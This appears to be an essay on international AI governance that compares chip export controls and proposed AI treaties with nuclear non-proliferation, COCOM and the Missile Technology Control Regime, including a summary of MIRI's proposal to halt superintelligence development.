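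Small violations also matter less with AI than with nuclear weapons. One crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually, as AI Frontiers points out. Chip controls can therefore tolerate leaks that would ruin nuclear controls. If smugglers deliver a few thousand chips to a state that needs hundreds of thousands, the controls have still mostly worked. But there is no obvious line between compliance and violation, so the coalition would have to keep moving its limits. Superintelligence could make AI more like the bomb by making small leaks much more dangerous.

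### Copied weights and ageing chips

AI chips go out of date quickly, so their suppliers get new leverage with each generation. A country that already has enough uranium for a bomb has little need to buy more, because uranium stays usable for centuries and the amount a bomb needs changes little. The closest nuclear equivalent to chips is reactor fuel, which has to be replaced regularly.

The progress that makes old chips obsolete also reduces the number of chips needed for a given capability. Chip controls can keep a rival behind for as long as the leader keeps improving, but they cannot keep any particular capability from that rival for long. This may be enough for an entente that wants a military lead, but not for a government that wants to permanently stop the spread of the ability to design a pathogen.

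*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can control. A dangerous model may meet all three conditions when it is new, then stop meeting them as costs fall.

Unlike someone who steals a bomb, someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like. Hatz notes that even advocates of controlling compute see no direct nuclear parallel to this danger. But the thief still needs chips to run the model on a large scale, so a coalition with far more compute keeps some of its advantage.

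AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that a few companies' control of the chip supply chain is temporary. Belfield thinks the chip supply chain may be easier to police than uranium because it has so few suppliers. Belfield is probably right about the near term and AI Frontiers about the long term. The nuclear chokepoint was not permanent either. Natural uranium is fairly common, so suppliers relied mainly on controlling the technology to enrich it. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is much harder to copy than a centrifuge, which gives the coalition more time but does not guarantee lasting control.

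### A treaty both superpowers wanted

In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more countries, including Sweden, Japan and Germany, might have the bomb by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect brought the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership, with serious treaty negotiations starting in 1965.

An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, say the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the superpowers agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

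From China's point of view, an entente looks more like the Baruch Plan than the NPT. It may look worse, since in the Baruch Plan the United States at least promised to give up its weapons eventually. With China opposed, other countries also have a second source of AI, whereas a country that wanted nuclear weapons in the 1970s could expect both superpowers to oppose it.

However, the coalition needs its rival less than the nuclear powers needed theirs. The Soviet Union had its own uranium, reactors and client states, so the NPT could not have worked without it. The most important chip suppliers, by contrast, are all American allies. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992. The treaty still held for most countries, but China gave Pakistan important help with its bomb before joining, which shows that one capable supplier outside a regime can do a lot of damage even if nearly everyone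 else cooperates.

### COCOM

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) is a closer model for the chip controls, because its members were suppliers restricting sales to a rival. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and eventually several other countries agreed on technologies they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. O'Keefe suggests that his plan could begin as a 21st-century COCOM.

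COCOM had something like an entente's exchange of benefits for cooperation on export controls. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States could end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s several neutral countries, including Sweden and Switzerland, tightened their controls on re-exports and got easier access to American technology in return.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, find it hard to say how well COCOM worked. In 1978 a former Pentagon official estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

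Members cheated when they thought others were cheating too. The Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which helped it build quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Governments also requested exceptions, which the rules allowed. They made thousands of these requests a year during the détente of the 1970s, and Washington's partners requested more as Washington did.

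The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology but often failed to use it well. British exporters of chemical equipment, for example, had to rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it said to use both hands and how many turns to make. Chinese companies are far better at learning from foreign technology and improving it. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues that COCOM worked despite constant complaints about enforcement. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* also says the controls succeeded, but notes that the isolation of the communist economies helped a great deal. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10 percent of COCOM members' trade, while China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

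The present controls also lack COCOM's joint timetable. When the United States announces restrictions before its allies do, Chinese companies can stockpile machines in the meantime. But Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a new COCOM, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides. The coalition could get much of the benefit by agreeing on a short list of controls and announcing them on the same day. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* finds that allies generally have the legal power to impose some chip controls, so willingness and enforcement matter too. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States should offset the controls' uneven costs.

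Coercing allies has backfired before. In the early 1980s the United States extended its sanctions on the Soviet Union to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

### The missile regime

Seven Western governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They agree to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and there are no inspectors.

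The Missile Technology Control Regime and American pressure slowed some missile and rocket programmes. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile, which European companies had helped to develop, and joined the regime in 1993. That year Russia also dropped a plan to give India the technology for an advanced rocket engine. India did not successfully fly its own version until 2014, and it joined the regime two years later. Membership gave both countries a way back to normal trade. The AI Diffusion Rule offered no similar route to the countries in its middle group.

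Members interpreted the limits to suit their sales. Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile despite American objections that the missile exceeded the limits. Sales by non-members undermined the limits more. North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria, and China supplied missiles to Pakistan and later sold armed drones to Middle Eastern countries that could not get comparable ones from the United States. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules for slower drones, partly so that its companies could compete. An entente could have the same trouble with AI services, since China already offers alternatives.

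### An agreement that binds its leaders

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a bargain in which the rivals themselves, the United States and China, would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, including in their own countries, possibly for decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction.

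The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so no American company could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could make more capable models without exceeding the compute limit. Research is harder to monitor than a data centre. Scher and colleagues propose relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

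Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement also places duties on the leading countries, but it would let companies that follow the safety rules keep training larger models, whereas the MIRI plan would require the leaders to stop. The MIRI plan avoids the main weakness of the NPT's disarmament promise because inspectors would check the most powerful members from the start. It also reduces the commitment problem, since neither superpower would gain a decisive lead that let it ignore its promises.

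Other states would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If they refused to join, they could face export controls, sanctions and eventually action to disrupt their projects. They would have little say at first, because only the United States and China would sit on the executive council. They would also find it harder to play the two powers off against each other. A poor country might reasonably prefer a competitive market for AI to rules controlled jointly by the two powers, unless it shared MIRI's fears about extinction.

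Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, and that governments are not yet willing to adopt it. A country that left the agreement could also resume training quickly because the chips would still exist. Today's chip controls could help such an agreement because they preserve the allies' hold on the supply chain for now, but they could also hinder it because they encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would make chips harder to track later.

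### Nuclear lessons for an entente

The nuclear lesson that applies best to AI is to offer benefits that need renewing, as reactor fuel did. Hosted models and new generations of chips can also be offered this way. The coalition should make its offers early, because governments that have spent billions on a frontier AI programme will probably be as reluctant to give it up as American allies were to stop a nuclear weapons programme.

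The NPT defined the non-nuclear states' obligations more precisely than the nuclear states'. In an AI entente, the leaders' promises need to be as precise as the recipients'. The leaders could state how much compute or money they will provide each year and let an outside body check that they do. The agreement could also come up for renewal every five years, so that recipients keep the leverage that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, when the NPT was extended indefinitely.

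Verification needs to start well before a treaty depends on it. Nuclear inspections took decades to develop. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes could also take years or decades, which may be too long if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. The coalition could start now with a chip registry and location checks, which would help it enforce its export controls even if no wider agreement followed.

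Nuclear inspections reassure neighbours such as Argentina and Brazil, but that reassurance is much harder to reproduce for AI because no inspector can yet tell how a country will use a general-purpose model. Members of an entente would therefore get less security from one another's compliance and have less reason to stay if the coalition stopped providing benefits.
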